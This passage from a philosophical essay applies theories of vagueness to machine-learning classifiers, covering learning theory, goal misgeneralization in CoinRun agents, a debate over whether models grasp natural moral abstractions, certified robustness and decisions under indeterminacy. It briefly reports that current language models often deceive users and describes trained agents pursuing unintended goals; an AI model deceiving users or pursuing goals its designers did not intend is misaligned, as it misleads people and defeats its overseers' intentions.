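3. If all the lists are identical, the overall list is the same as each of them.
4. The overall verdict on a sentence depends only on what the lists say about that sentence.
5. Every list can make a difference to the result in at least one situation.

They prove that supervaluationism is the only rule that meets all five.

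Majority voting fails the second condition, as the eleven cutoffs for "crowded" show. Under six of them (45 to 50), 50 people are a crowd. Under six of them (50 to 55), 49 people are not a crowd. Only the cutoff of 50 makes both statements true. A majority therefore accepts "50 people are a crowd" and accepts "49 people are not", but rejects the two joined by "and". The problem would not show up in a classifier that labels one room at a time, because its labels would match those of a classifier with a cutoff of 50, but it would affect a system that also reasons from its labels.

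The epistemicist's definition follows only one of the lists. List and colleagues call such a rule a dictatorship and link it to the epistemic theory. The rule leaves no gaps, but it fails the fifth condition. Epistemicists can accept this because they think the other cutoffs are only ones the word might have had, and see no reason for those to affect its actual cutoff. Contextualists also follow one list at a time, but which list they follow depends on the context.

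The theorem therefore refutes neither rival, but it does mean that a designer cannot give several sharpenings equal standing, keep ordinary logic, and also get a label in every case. The label in every case is probably the easiest of these to give up. The designer could instead accept that both labels can be true together. List and colleagues show that if the second condition is replaced by its mirror image, the only rule left is subvaluationism, on which a statement is true if at least one sharpening makes it true. Room A would then be both crowded and not crowded, just as many people said that the man of middling height was both tall and not tall.

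### What realizability assumes

The usual theory of machine learning starts from the epistemicist's definition. It measures a rule *h* by its error, the probability that *h*(*x*) differs from the true label of a randomly drawn input *x*. This definition assumes that every input has a true label.

Realizability assumes that a complete true rule for the word exists and that the learner's repertoire contains it. Designers mostly worry about the second assumption and enlarge the repertoire to be safe, but this cannot help if no such rule exists.

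El-Yaniv and Wiener's policy of answering only when all the surviving rules agree looks supervaluationist, but their proof that it never errs is epistemicist. In the proof, the surviving rules are candidates for the one true rule, whereas supervaluationists don't think any one sharpening is uniquely correct. Similarly, according to *Can vagueness cut out at any order*, epistemicists and supervaluationists can both use Williamson's formal framework for the word "definitely", but only epistemicists think that one of its interpretations is uniquely correct.

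Learning theorists do not have to assume realizability. In agnostic learning, the setting of Gelbhart and El-Yaniv's method, the learner only tries to do about as well as the best rule available to it. If 60 per cent of speakers call Room A crowded, the best output is "crowded", which will disagree with 40 per cent of speakers however much the learner knows. Applied to every headcount, the same reasoning gives the majority's cutoff of 51 from the earlier survey example. This approach does not need a hidden fact about rooms, but Williamson rejects majority opinion as a test of truth, and a supervaluationist treats 51 as one admissible cutoff among others.

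Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, say that research on aligning AI systems with human values often assumes that a deterministic description of people's preferences already exists or that an artificial agent could discover it. They distinguish normative uncertainty, in which the agent has yet to learn some feature of its environment, from normative indeterminacy, in which no prior standard or consensus exists and the specification is therefore incomplete. An epistemicist would treat every doubtful case of "harm" as uncertain. Dobbe and colleagues think that many are indeterminate, and that developers can resolve these only by involving the people affected and leaving room for their dissent. A learner can represent indeterminacy, for instance with a set of rules that is not meant to be narrowed to one, but someone has to specify that the set should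 not be narrowed, because the labels alone will not show this.

### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In the best-known example, which Armstrong described on AXRP, agents were trained to play CoinRun, a simple platform game won by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the right.

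Calling this a failure assumes that the intended goal determines what counts as success on the new levels. In CoinRun it plainly does. But suppose that a robot learns to keep halls from becoming crowded, and in a new building it starts sending people out of a 100-square-metre hall when there are 50 inside. An epistemicist must say that the robot has misgeneralized if the hidden cutoff is 53, and has done exactly what its designers wanted if it is 50, though nobody could ever know which. A supervaluationist would say that the goal leaves the case open, so the robot has not departed from it, but would have if it had started at 30 people. A contextualist would say that the robot has pursued the wrong goal if it works for the host, but not if it works for the inspector, who would have wanted it to start even sooner.

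A definition that works for vague goals would count a system as misgeneralizing only when it acts against every admissible reading of what its designers intended. The CoinRun agents fail by that standard too, because running past the coin is wrong on every sensible reading. Armstrong's description is close to this definition. He says that the agents failed to extrapolate "what the goals reasonably could be", which allows for more than one reading.

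### Reference magnets

If there is a hidden cutoff, something must determine where it falls. Past use seems to leave several places open, so some philosophers have looked to the world as well as to use. Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) answers an argument by Hilary Putnam. Putnam supposed that the only constraint on what words refer to is that people's best overall theory should come out true. Given a large enough world, any consistent theory can come out true in countless ways, so words could refer to almost anything. Lewis replies that words plainly have fairly definite meanings, so there must be a further constraint, which he finds in the things that words refer to.

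Lewis argues that some properties mark real similarities between things, and that this makes them more eligible to be meant. He calls these properties natural and allows that naturalness comes in degrees. Philosophers invented the word "grue" for things that are green up to a certain date and blue after it. A word can mean grue, as "grue" itself does, but an interpretation is worse if it gives this meaning to an ordinary colour word. Lewis also thinks that a man who has only ever added small numbers means plus and not quus, because quus is "worse by a disjunction" and nothing the man has said or done counts in its favour. Philosophers now call highly eligible properties reference magnets.

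Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, uses Newton's word "mass" to show how a magnet could break a tie between two candidate meanings. Field argued that Newtonian use was evenly balanced between rest mass and relativistic mass. But Williams says that physicists today usually mean rest mass, which they find more interesting because it does not depend on the observer's frame of reference. When they say that Newton had a theory of mass, they interpret him as talking about rest mass. If that is right, Newton's word had a definite meaning even though its use was evenly balanced.

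Reference magnets could determine what kind of thing a word is used to measure, but they seem unable to determine where a vague word begins to apply. Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with a cat-shaped portion of miscellaneous matter that always follows a few steps behind him. Bruce is much easier to refer to, because the density and chemistry of matter change abruptly at his boundary. Nothing changes abruptly when the fiftieth person enters a hall, and "at least 50 people" is no more natural than "at least 53".

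Magnets may not even help with Room B, the small room with 30 people in it. Lewis measures a property's naturalness by the length of its shortest definition in terms of perfectly natural properties, which he expects physics to identify. A rule that counts people is, if anything, simpler than one that counts people and divides by the floor area. So a robot that relied only on its training labels and a preference for simple properties would choose the wrong rule. The headcount rule is ruled out by how people use the word "crowded", since they readily apply it to Room B.

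Magnets also conflict with Williamson's explanation of why nobody can find a cutoff. That explanation relies on what Domosławski (2022) calls semantic plasticity, the conjecture that even tiny changes in use slightly change what a word means. A magnet would hold the meaning in place while use varied. The more firmly nature fixed a boundary, the less Williamson could appeal to nearby meanings to explain our ignorance of it. Magnets are therefore most plausible for words like "gold", whose boundary scientists can investigate, and least plausible for the words that epistemicism was meant to explain.

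Williams has a more basic doubt, which is that he has no idea what a definition of "shoe" or "string" in the vocabulary of microphysics would look like. He considers three repairs:

- Natural properties might also occur in fields such as biology and geology, which would shorten many definitions. But it is still unclear how to define artefacts, or ethical words, in those terms.
- Naturalness might be a basic comparison between properties, with no definitions involved. Then one interpretation of "rock", "tree" and "human" could beat another on two words out of three, lose to a third interpretation on two out of three, and leave no overall winner.
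- The measure might be the length of a definition in some ordinary language, such as English. But if the French apply "vert" to slightly bluer things than English speakers call "green", this measure would wrongly pull "vert" towards green. It is also hard to say why English should have this role and not Mandarin.

*The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* defends Lewis by denying that he held the theory his critics attack. On this reading, "meaning is use plus naturalness" is a useful rule of thumb that sometimes fails. That may well be fair to Lewis, but a rule of thumb cannot give the epistemicist an exact cutoff.

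The third repair has a difficulty familiar in machine learning. A learner's preference for simple rules depends on how it represents its inputs, and the designer chooses much of that representation. If the robot records density directly, the density rule becomes the simplest. Recording density will often be a good decision, but it reflects the designer's idea of what matters and adds no evidence about what "crowded" means.

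### Do good learners converge?

According to a related hypothesis, the world's structure leads almost any capable learner to the same concepts, which supporters call natural abstractions. If the hypothesis is right, a designer could check a classifier's concept against those of other capable learners without first working out what makes a property natural.

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives reasons to expect advanced AI systems to converge with people on some concepts and not on others. An advanced system may find no better way to pick out dogs and trees than the features people use. It may well develop concepts in physics and mathematics that people lack. Many other concepts exist only because of a purpose, such as "pawn", which nobody would think of without chess. "Crowded" probably belongs between "tree" and "pawn", because it depends on the size of human bodies and on what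 people want to do in a room, while "consent" seems closer to "pawn".

In *Dialogue*, a conversation from January 2026, Alfour and davidad disagree about the most ambitious version of the hypothesis, which concerns moral goodness. The AI safety researcher known as davidad believes that somewhere between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, language models went from mirroring human values to grasping a natural abstraction of what it means to be good. He thinks the most efficient way to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and correct them by finding more coherent explanations, so a sense of morality comes with general ability. He compares goodness to integration in mathematics. The idea of an integral is simple, but computing one can take many unrelated tricks, and he expects that aliens would have mostly the same tricks.

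Gabriel Alfour denies that humans or language models have discovered any such abstraction. He finds that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how people ask, and thinks a model can learn what people believe about goodness more easily than what is good. If morality were like integration, he says, it would by now have a standard definition, and classes of moral problems would have known solutions. Davidad answers that mathematicians could calculate the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral. He accepts that current models often deceive their users, but thinks a learner can grasp a concept and still make mistakes with it, as calculus students do in exams.

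Alfour and Davidad come closest to a test when Alfour lists what would change his mind. His examples include reliable solutions to coordination problems, an analysis of morality that makes sense to people both sides regard as experts, and answers to lasting disputes, such as those over abortion and euthanasia, that become common knowledge. Davidad predicts that much of the confusion about the classic dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032. His evidence so far is weaker. His confidence returned largely through long conversations with language models, and Alfour objects that such conversations also train the person who has them. Agreement between models would not settle the matter either, since they learn from much the same human writing and their agreement could reflect its habits rather than anything natural.

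Even if davidad is right, the abstraction may lack sharp edges. When asked about abortion, he says that a fetus's moral status increases gradually as it develops, from almost no weight in the first weeks to very great weight once it could survive outside the womb. Alfour disputes both ends of this scale and doubts that viability is the right criterion. But if every good learner came to share davidad's view, they would have converged on a gradual scale, which is what a sorites argument requires. Learners who agreed completely about the concept might also agree about which cases it leaves open. Convergence would then favour supervaluationism, with nature determining the set of admissible sharpenings but no single cutoff.

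### Caring about an answer that may not exist

Armstrong told AXRP that there is no "true essence of human value out there". People have many separate values and preferences, formed in particular real and imagined situations, and these often contradict each other when someone tries to formalize or extend them. He concludes that, without an essence, theory guarantees neither success nor failure in aligning AI, and researchers have to find out by experiment which ways of extending values work. If there were an essence, aligning an AI system with it would have to be possible in theory, though people might still fail in practice.

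Armstrong's example is legal equality. People developed the idea that everyone is equal before the law from their strong but inconsistent feelings about fairness, and it leaves many other kinds of inequality in place. Armstrong considers this a successful extension, but suspects that people who started again from the same feelings might arrive at a different concept. Human rights have been relatively easy to extend because few creatures are nearly human. If large numbers of Neanderthals had survived, the concept would have been much harder to apply.

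A believer in natural abstractions can reply that we should expect scattered, conflicting pieces until someone finds the theory that unites them. Davidad compares this to physics, where he is sure that some idea unifies quantum mechanics and general relativity, though no one has found it. Armstrong answers that physics is a special case because the underlying reality turned out to be remarkably simple. There is no similar evidence that human values are parts of one simple whole.

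Armstrong still needs a way to exclude absurd extensions. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked him about a person who wants a high bank balance until the public record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and a low one from then on. All the person's past choices fit this preference and the ordinary one equally well. Armstrong would ignore the odd preference unless something in the person's behaviour hinted at the change. This is sensible and very similar to Lewis's presumption in favour of plus. But Armstrong relies on human judgement to decide which changes in the world are relevant, whereas Lewis thinks the relevant similarities exist regardless of what anyone judges.

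In his January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself here, separates whether a way of extending a concept is objectively correct from whether people care which one an AI system adopts. He doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to medical experiments on pigs. People may still want their values extended in a particular way because it is theirs, even if they can't describe it. Carlsmith calls the skill an AI system would need to extend them that way "human-like philosophy", and he worries less about whether advanced systems will have it than about whether they will use it.

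Carlsmith extends the doubt beyond ethics. When science changes how people understand the world, there may be no true answer about whether their old concepts still apply, and whether they keep a concept may depend partly on their dispositions. He expects more convergence in subjects where failed predictions provide feedback, which ethics lacks. Different alien species would probably reason similarly about whether a new technology is safe, because some ways of reasoning predict accidents better than others.

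Epistemicists can correctly reply that people's strong feelings about the pigs are no evidence that the question lacks an answer, and may even suggest that people think it has one. But Carlsmith claims only that there may be no objective answer. His point is a bigger problem for permissive supervaluationists. If people care which sharpening an AI system uses, "any output is allowed" is a poor definition of success in the borderline region, even if no output there is false. The definition should at least require that the people affected would accept the system's choice of sharpening.

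That suggests another definition: an output is correct if certain people would endorse it after careful reflection. This definition is relative, like the contextualist's, because different people may reflect in different ways. Carlsmith compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" with the familiar question of whom an AI system should be aligned to. Under this definition, a right answer exists only where the chosen people's reflection would lead to one.

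It is also hard to check, but for a different reason from the epistemicist's. Carlsmith imagines a very capable system trying to determine whether some way of influencing people is manipulative. The system can predict that people will say no if it explains the matter one way and yes if it explains it another way. To find out what they would endorse, it has to choose an explanation, and whether that choice is manipulative is part of the original question.

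## Small changes and the edges of the doubtful region

Under any of these definitions of correctness, a classifier that gives more than one verdict has to switch somewhere, and near the switch a tiny change in the input changes the output. Many people feel this should never happen with vague words. They are relying on the tolerance principle, which holds that a small enough change never alters the verdict. Step 2 of the sorites applies the principle to one person leaving a hall.

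Engineers want tolerance for a different reason. Many trained networks change their label for a picture after changes too small for anyone to see, and attackers can search for such changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) calls a classifier ε-robust at an input if it gives the same label to every input within a distance ε of it. The tolerance principle requires ε-robustness at every input.

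### The sorites for classifiers

A short proof shows that only a useless classifier can meet that requirement. Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's output for input *x*, and suppose that:

1. *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*) whenever *x* and *y* are at most ε apart.
2. A chain of steps, each no longer than ε, connects any two inputs.

By the second assumption, any two inputs *a* and *b* are joined by a chain *a* = *x*<sub>0</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*m*</sub> = *b* in which neighbours are at most ε apart. By the first, *f*(*x*<sub>0</sub>) = *f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) = … = *f*(*x*<sub>*m*</sub>), so *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*), and the classifier gives the same verdict on every input. The earlier trick of emptying a hall one person at a time relies on such a chain.

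The proof assumes nothing about truth or meaning, so supporters of any of the three theories have to accept it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) states the result: "No useful classifier can be robust everywhere."

A tolerant classifier can still be useful if the second assumption is false. If every hall held either at most 40 people or at least 60, the robot could ignore any change of up to 19 people and still give both verdicts. But vague words usually have cases in between, and those cases make a sorites possible.

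### A buffer of "no verdict"

If the robot can abstain, it can satisfy a weaker kind of tolerance. Suppose it calls halls with up to 44 people "not crowded", gives no verdict from 45 to 54, and calls halls with 55 or more "crowded". Adding ten people or fewer to a hall can then never change the verdict from "not crowded" to "crowded", because 44 and 55 are 11 apart.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build image classifiers on this plan. They add an output, ⊥, which means that the network gives no answer. Two outputs count as agreeing if they are the same or at least one is ⊥. A classifier is ε-globally-robust if its outputs agree for every pair of inputs at most ε apart. The proof above fails for this condition because agreement is not transitive. "Not crowded" at 44 people agrees with ⊥ at 50, and ⊥ at 50 agrees with "crowded" at 60, but "not crowded"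 and "crowded" do not agree.

Leino and colleagues calculate a limit on how fast each label's score can change as the input changes. The network answers only if the winning label would stay ahead after an input change of size ε, even if its score fell and its rival's rose as fast as these limits allow.

Suppose the robot scores "crowded" at *n* points and "not crowded" at 99 − *n*, where *n* is the number of people. It would normally switch to "crowded" at 50. Each score changes by one point per person, so a change of five people can reduce the lead by at most ten points, and the robot needs a lead of more than ten to answer. At 55 people the scores are 55 and 44, and it answers. At 54 the lead is only nine, and it abstains from there down to 45. Because a change of five people cannot reverse any verdict, opposite verdicts are always more than ten people apart.

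Leino and colleagues tested their networks on standard image sets. In the table, ε is the size of the combined change to all the pixels, and a label is certified if it provably stays the same under any change of that size.

| Images | ε | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.14 | 77.0% | 58.4% |
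| Tiny-Imagenet (more varied photographs) | 0.14 | 35.5% | 22.4% |

In the two MNIST rows, the share of certified answers falls quickly as the tolerance grows. Certification also lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat. A network with ordinary training got 85.7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs right, but none of its answers passed the check.

A ⊥ from such a network does not mean that the case is borderline. Leino and colleagues never count ⊥ as correct during training, and ideally they would see it only on inputs unlike any real data. But a strict supervaluationist counts it as correct for a hall with 52 people. The buffer also surrounds the network's own switching point, wherever that is. If the robot switched at 53, it would abstain on counts from 48 to 57 and call a hall with 47 people "not crowded", although 47 is borderline.

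### Confidence in place of an extra output

Later work replaces the extra output with a threshold τ on confidence, the probability that the network assigns to its chosen label. The definition in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) requires that if the network labels an input with confidence above τ, it gives every input within ε the same label. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) finds this too strict and requires matching labels only when the network is confident in both. In its example, a network is 95 per cent sure that a picture shows a dog, but after a few pixels change, it is 60 per cent sure that the picture shows a cat. A system that rejects every answer below 80 per cent would never act on the cat label.

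The 2026 definition matches Leino and colleagues' if ⊥ replaces every answer whose confidence is not above τ. Suppose the robot's confidence is low from 45 to 54 people and its answer switches from "not crowded" to "crowded" at 50. It then meets the 2024 definition only for changes of up to five people, because a confident "crowded" at 55 is six away from a hesitant "not crowded" at 49. It meets the 2026 definition for changes of up to ten.

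Certification now works for much larger networks than in 2021. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certifies image networks with one to two billion parameters by extending earlier work that limits how fast a network's scores can change. But Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, language models included, that anyone has certified at comparable distances. A platform that moderates posts with a language model therefore cannot yet expect such a guarantee.

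Even when a guarantee is available, it covers only stability, not correctness. As Brau and colleagues point out, if a network is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate guarantees only that it will also be wrong about neighbouring inputs. A robot that counts heads is wrong about Room B, and would still be wrong if 14 more people squeezed in.

Some small changes should matter. Deleting "not" from "I do not consent" reverses its meaning, so a consent classifier that gave the same answer after every one-word change would be dangerous. The designer has to measure distance so that a small step is unimportant to whether the word applies, as adding or removing one person is to whether a room is "crowded".

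The software that issues certificates can also be wrong. Tobler and colleagues found that Leino and colleagues' program would certify any input that gave all the labels equal scores, even though such an input lies exactly on the boundary. They also altered a network so that the program certified nearly all of its answers on 10,000 test digits, then found changes within the certified distance that changed the network's answer on 8,682 of them. Their replacement for the program comes with a machine-checked proof.

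### Borderline borderline cases

The buffer prevents a jump from "not crowded" to "crowded", but the output still changes from "no verdict" at 54 people to "crowded" at 55. If "no verdict" counts as a third output, the original proof applies again. If one more person never changes the robot's output, the output must be the same for every number of people. A fourth output for cases that are not clearly doubtful would only create new edges. Adding any finite number of intermediate categories "just delays the inevitable", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

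Fine's 1975 theory includes an operator, "definitely", for describing the problem. "Definitely crowded" is true of a hall if the hall is crowded on every admissible sharpening. A borderline case is one that is neither definitely crowded nor definitely not crowded. If the admissible cutoffs run from 45 to 55, a hall is definitely crowded from 55 people upwards. But it may be unclear exactly which cutoffs are admissible. Suppose there are three reasonable lists:

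| People | Definitely crowded if cutoffs 46–54 are admissible | … if 45–55 are | … if 44–56 are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | no | no | no |
| 54 | yes | no | no |
| 55 | yes | yes | no |
| 56 | yes | yes | yes |

Halls with 54 and 55 people are borderline cases of "definitely crowded", that is, borderline borderline cases. A hall with 56 people is definitely definitely crowded. It may also be unclear which lists are reasonable, and the same doubt may arise at every further level. If each further "definitely" requires one more person, the word can be applied 46 times to a hall with 100 people, but not 47. A robot designed to answer only when a case was definite at every level would never answer.

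Some philosophers, including Wright, regard higher-order vagueness as an illusion, partly because nobody outside philosophy talks about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that people also avoid repeating "know", as in "I know that I know that I know", because such sentences are confusing, though still meaningful. The imagined survey of English speakers illustrates the defenders' point, since its figures don't show where clear cases begin.

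### Fine's case against borderline cases

Fine came to think that the regress shows a mistake in the usual definition of vagueness. In *The possibility of vagueness*, Fine (2015) considers a word that has no borderline cases but has a borderline borderline case. The word is still indeterminate to some extent, so its vagueness cannot consist in having borderline cases. If the definition also includes borderline borderline cases, the same objection arises one level up. Fine therefore looks for vagueness in a whole range of cases. He compares the range to a row of stepping stones that is uneven although no single stone is.

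For the hall, imagine answering "crowded" or "not crowded" for each of the 21 headcounts from 60 down to 40. There are 2<sup>21</sup>, or 2,097,152, possible sets of answers:

- One set calls every hall crowded, which is false of the hall with 40 people.
- One set calls no hall crowded, which is false of the hall with 60.
- 2,097,130 sets switch back to "crowded" at some point after "not crowded", although people have only been leaving.
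- The remaining 20 sets switch once, and each has a sharp line between two neighbouring halls.

Fine denies all of them, including the last 20, and says this is what it means for the word to be indeterminate over the series. Those 20 sets are the 20 cutoffs in the robot's original version space, so on this view every rule it could have learned was false.

Denying every set of answers contradicts classical logic, and Fine proposes a weaker logic that permits it. Even in that logic, a single case cannot be indeterminate in the same sense. One hall has only two possible answers, and denying both means saying that it is not crowded while also denying that it is not crowded, which is a contradiction. Fine's 2020 book *Vagueness: A Global Approach* develops this into the claim that an intrinsically borderline case is logically impossible.

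The Stanford Encyclopedia compares borderline status on this view to the bubble in a spirit level. A person questioned about each hall in turn must suspend judgement somewhere, but not at any particular hall. Similarly, for changes of one person, Leino and colleagues' definition requires at least one ⊥ between "not crowded" and "crowded" but does not determine which hall gets it. However, the robot has to treat ⊥ as giving no verdict, because if it uses ⊥ to report a third status, incompatible with the other two, it draws two sharp lines instead of one.

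Critics have found serious difficulties with Fine's proposal. In his logic, someone who knows that two statements are not both true, and that the first is true, cannot always conclude that the second is false. Ditter (2020), in *Fine on the Possibility of Vagueness*, shows that a natural extension of the logic can define another kind of "not" that brings back the sorites paradox. Room C is also hard for Fine to explain, because its telepresence robots make it a doubtful case without any series of similar rooms. Fine's account works best for words with a scale, so a designer who adopts it still needs another way to recognize doubtful cases like Room C.

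### The three theories and the regress

Epistemicists give the simplest answer, that every level has a sharp edge nobody can find. If the hidden cutoff for "crowded" is 50 people and usage could easily have moved it by five, then by the earlier margin-for-error reasoning, people can know that a hall is crowded from 55 upwards. Knowing that they know requires a second margin and, if that margin is also five, begins at 60. A trainer who labels a hall with 57 people may therefore know that it is crowded without knowing that the label is safe to give. The answer is consistent, but it requires an endless series of hidden boundaries, which will seem even less plausible to people who already find one hard to believe.

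Supervaluationists can apply their theory to its own vocabulary. A hall with 54 people is borderline on some lists of admissible cutoffs and not on others, so "54 people is a borderline case" is neither true nor false. They must then either stop at a sharp list or admit that they can state their theory only in vague terms. The second option is more honest, but a classifier's designer cannot take it because the program needs an exact list.

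A contextualist can say that the edge of the doubtful region moves like any other boundary, so it is never between 54 and 55 while someone is comparing them. Raffman adds that calling a case borderline is always optional. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports her evidence that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. But a threshold in a working program does not move when someone compares the cases on either side of it. Once the designer has fixed the context, the contextualist needs an answer from one of the other theories.

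### Choosing the threshold

So no theory gives the designer a threshold that the word's meaning makes correct. Critics of degree theories raise a similar problem when they ask what could make a coat red to degree 0.322 and not 0.321. *The Problem of Artificial Precision in Theories of Vagueness* (Marra, 2013) discusses this objection. A degree theorist must answer it because the degree is supposed to be a fact about the coat, but a designer who sets a confidence threshold at 0.80 instead of 0.81 needs only a practical reason, provided that nobody presents the threshold as a discovery about the word.

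The main practical considerations are stability and coverage. If all headcounts from 1 to 100 are equally common, they compare as follows:

| No verdict for | Largest change that cannot reverse a verdict | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no headcount | none | 100% |
| 50 only | 1 person | 99% |
| 45 to 54 | 10 people | 90% |
| 44 to 55 | 12 people | 88% |
| 41 to 59 | 19 people | 81% |

Each extra person of stability reduces coverage by one percentage point, so these figures do not favour any one width. If the robot abstains on a clear case, it withholds an answer it could have given, but if it answers in a borderline case, it gives a verdict that the word may not support. When the second mistake is worse, the designer should make the robot abstain on the doubtful edge cases too. With the three lists above, that means abstaining throughout the range 44 to 55, because only halls outside it get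 the same definite verdict on every list. Going up one level in this way reduces coverage by two points, and going up every level would reduce it to zero.

Engineers can sometimes prove that a classifier's confidence threshold is too low. Athavale and colleagues checked a network that recognizes activities such as walking and standing from 561 sensor readings, allowing each reading to change by 0.01. With the threshold τ at 0.6, their program found two neighbouring inputs with confident but different labels. At 0.9, it proved that no such pair exists, and at 0.7 and 0.8 it ran out of time. The lowest stable threshold is therefore between 0.6 and 0.9. Raising the threshold further can never break the guarantee, so stability sets only a lower limit. The designer still has to decide how many unanswered cases are acceptable.

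The robot can make the remaining edge less misleading by reporting its scores. Brau and colleagues note that a classifier's scores can change gradually even though its label has to jump at a boundary. A user who sees "no verdict, lead of 9" for 54 people and "crowded, lead of 11" for 55 can tell that the two halls are almost alike.

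## Choosing an action when the concept gives no verdict

A classifier can report "no verdict" and stop, but a robot at the door of a doubtful room has to do something. It can decide as best it can, abstain, ask a person, or follow a stipulated boundary. Which option makes sense depends partly on what the robot is missing, which the three theories disagree about.

Suppose a venue has promised its guests that the robot will never pass through a crowded room. The robot comes to Room A, which has 52 people in 100 square metres. It loses 100 points for passing through if the room is crowded, 10 for stopping needlessly, and 2 for asking a member of staff. The possible cutoffs run from 45 to 55 people, and the room counts as crowded under eight of the eleven.

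| Action | Cost if the cutoff is 45 to 52 (crowded) | Cost if it is 53 to 55 (not crowded) |
|---|---|---|
| pass through | 100 | 0 |
| stop | 0 | 10 |
| ask, and get the right answer | 2 | 2 |

The word "crowded" matters because of the promise. If the venue cared only about collisions, the robot could ignore the word and estimate the chance of bumping into one of 52 people. Williams (2017) points out in *Indeterminate Oughts* that almost any vague word can create doubt about what someone ought to do if it is used in a promise, law or contract.

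### Deciding by expected cost

An epistemicist can treat Room A like any other gamble. If the robot gives each cutoff an equal chance of being the true one, passing has an expected cost of 8/11 × 100, or about 73, and stopping has an expected cost of 3/11 × 10, or about 2.7. The robot should stop. The same calculation works for other rooms:

| People in 100 m² | Cutoffs that make the room crowded | Expected cost of passing | Expected cost of stopping |
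|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0 of 11 | 0 | 10 |
| 45 | 1 of 11 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 46 | 2 of 11 | 18.2 | 8.2 |
| 49 | 5 of 11 | 45.5 | 5.5 |
| 52 | 8 of 11 | 72.7 | 2.7 |

From 46 people upwards, stopping is the better choice. But the most probable label for a room with 46 to 49 people is "not crowded", so a robot that acted on the most probable label would walk through those rooms. The threshold for stopping is therefore lower than the threshold for labelling a room "crowded", and choosing when to stop requires the classifier's probabilities, not just its label.

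With 45 people, the two penalties are exactly equal, and a slightly smaller penalty for stopping would settle the matter. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks such a small improvement to one option does not settle a hard choice between values. Someone torn between giving to an arts charity and a homeless charity is still torn when one of them stands to gain an extra penny. The robot avoids this difficulty only because whoever set the penalties at 100 and 10 has already compared a broken promise with a delay.

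Williams agrees that if epistemicism is right, a borderline promise calls for the same treatment as a promise one can't remember making, but doubts that Williamson's version can cover moral words. The inhabitants of two planets might both use "permissible" to praise, blame and guide action, but apply it according to different moral theories. Visitors from one to the other would think that they disagreed about what is permissible, not that the word had a different meaning on each planet. If so, the meaning of "permissible" stays the same through large changes in use, whereas Williamson explains our ignorance of cutoffs by supposing that small changes in use shift them. The cutoff for "crowded" may well shift in that way, so the objection doesn't affect the calculation for Room A, though it would matter for a robot instructed to do nothing impermissible.

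### Abstaining at the door

A robot that abstains still stands at the door, and if the room is not crowded, this incurs the same loss of 10 as a deliberate stop. A strict supervaluationist regards "no verdict" as the right label for Room A, but that label does not determine what the robot should do, so the designer has to choose a default action.

Stopping is a good default here because it does little harm and is easy to reverse. The robot can set off a minute later, but it cannot undo a walk through a crowded room. The default would be wrong if the robot were carrying a defibrillator to a patient on the far side. If the loss from a needless stop were 500, the expected loss from stopping would be 136, and an epistemicist would send the robot through.

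### One sharpening at a time

Supervaluationists cannot use these calculations as they stand, because they do not think that 8/11 is the probability of any fact. Stopping is best on the sharpenings that put the cutoff anywhere from 45 to 52, and passing is best on those that put it from 53 to 55, so neither action is best on every sharpening.

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, develops a theory for such choices from a story about a machine called the Cabinet. A man called Alpha is about to enter it, and a man called Omega will come out, but it will be indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers Alpha a deal in which he pays about 100 dollars now and Omega receives thousands later. Alpha cares only about himself, and would otherwise spend the money on a last party. In units of benefit to Alpha, the choice looks like this:

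| Choice | If Alpha is Omega | If he is not |
|---|---|---|
| invest | +100 | −100 |
| refuse | +10 | −90 |

If the Cabinet gave Alpha an ordinary 50 per cent chance of survival, investing would have an expected value of 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. When his survival is indeterminate, he has no such chance with which to weight the outcomes. If he refused however large the prize, he would be treating Omega as someone else, and if he always invested, he would be treating Omega as himself. Williams argues that investing only when the prize is large enough makes sense only for epistemicists and degree theorists. That leaves a fourth pattern, in which Alpha would sometimes invest and sometimes refuse if he faced the same offer repeatedly with his memory wiped each time.

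Two rules produce this pattern. Caprice permits any action that is best on at least one sharpening. Randomize adds that the agent should choose among those actions at random, giving each a probability equal to the share of sharpenings that favour it. Under Randomize, the robot at Room A would stop with probability 8/11 and pass with probability 3/11.

Randomize is a poor rule for this robot because it depends on how many sharpenings favour an action but not on how much is at stake on each. If the penalty for passing through a crowded room were a million points instead of 100, the robot would still pass three times in eleven. Williams does not claim that all indeterminacy calls for this response, and a promise to guests seems to be an exception. Caprice alone is easier to accept, since it allows the robot to stop every time. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule would require the robot to stop,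 because it selects, from the actions that are best on at least one sharpening, the one whose worst outcome is least bad.

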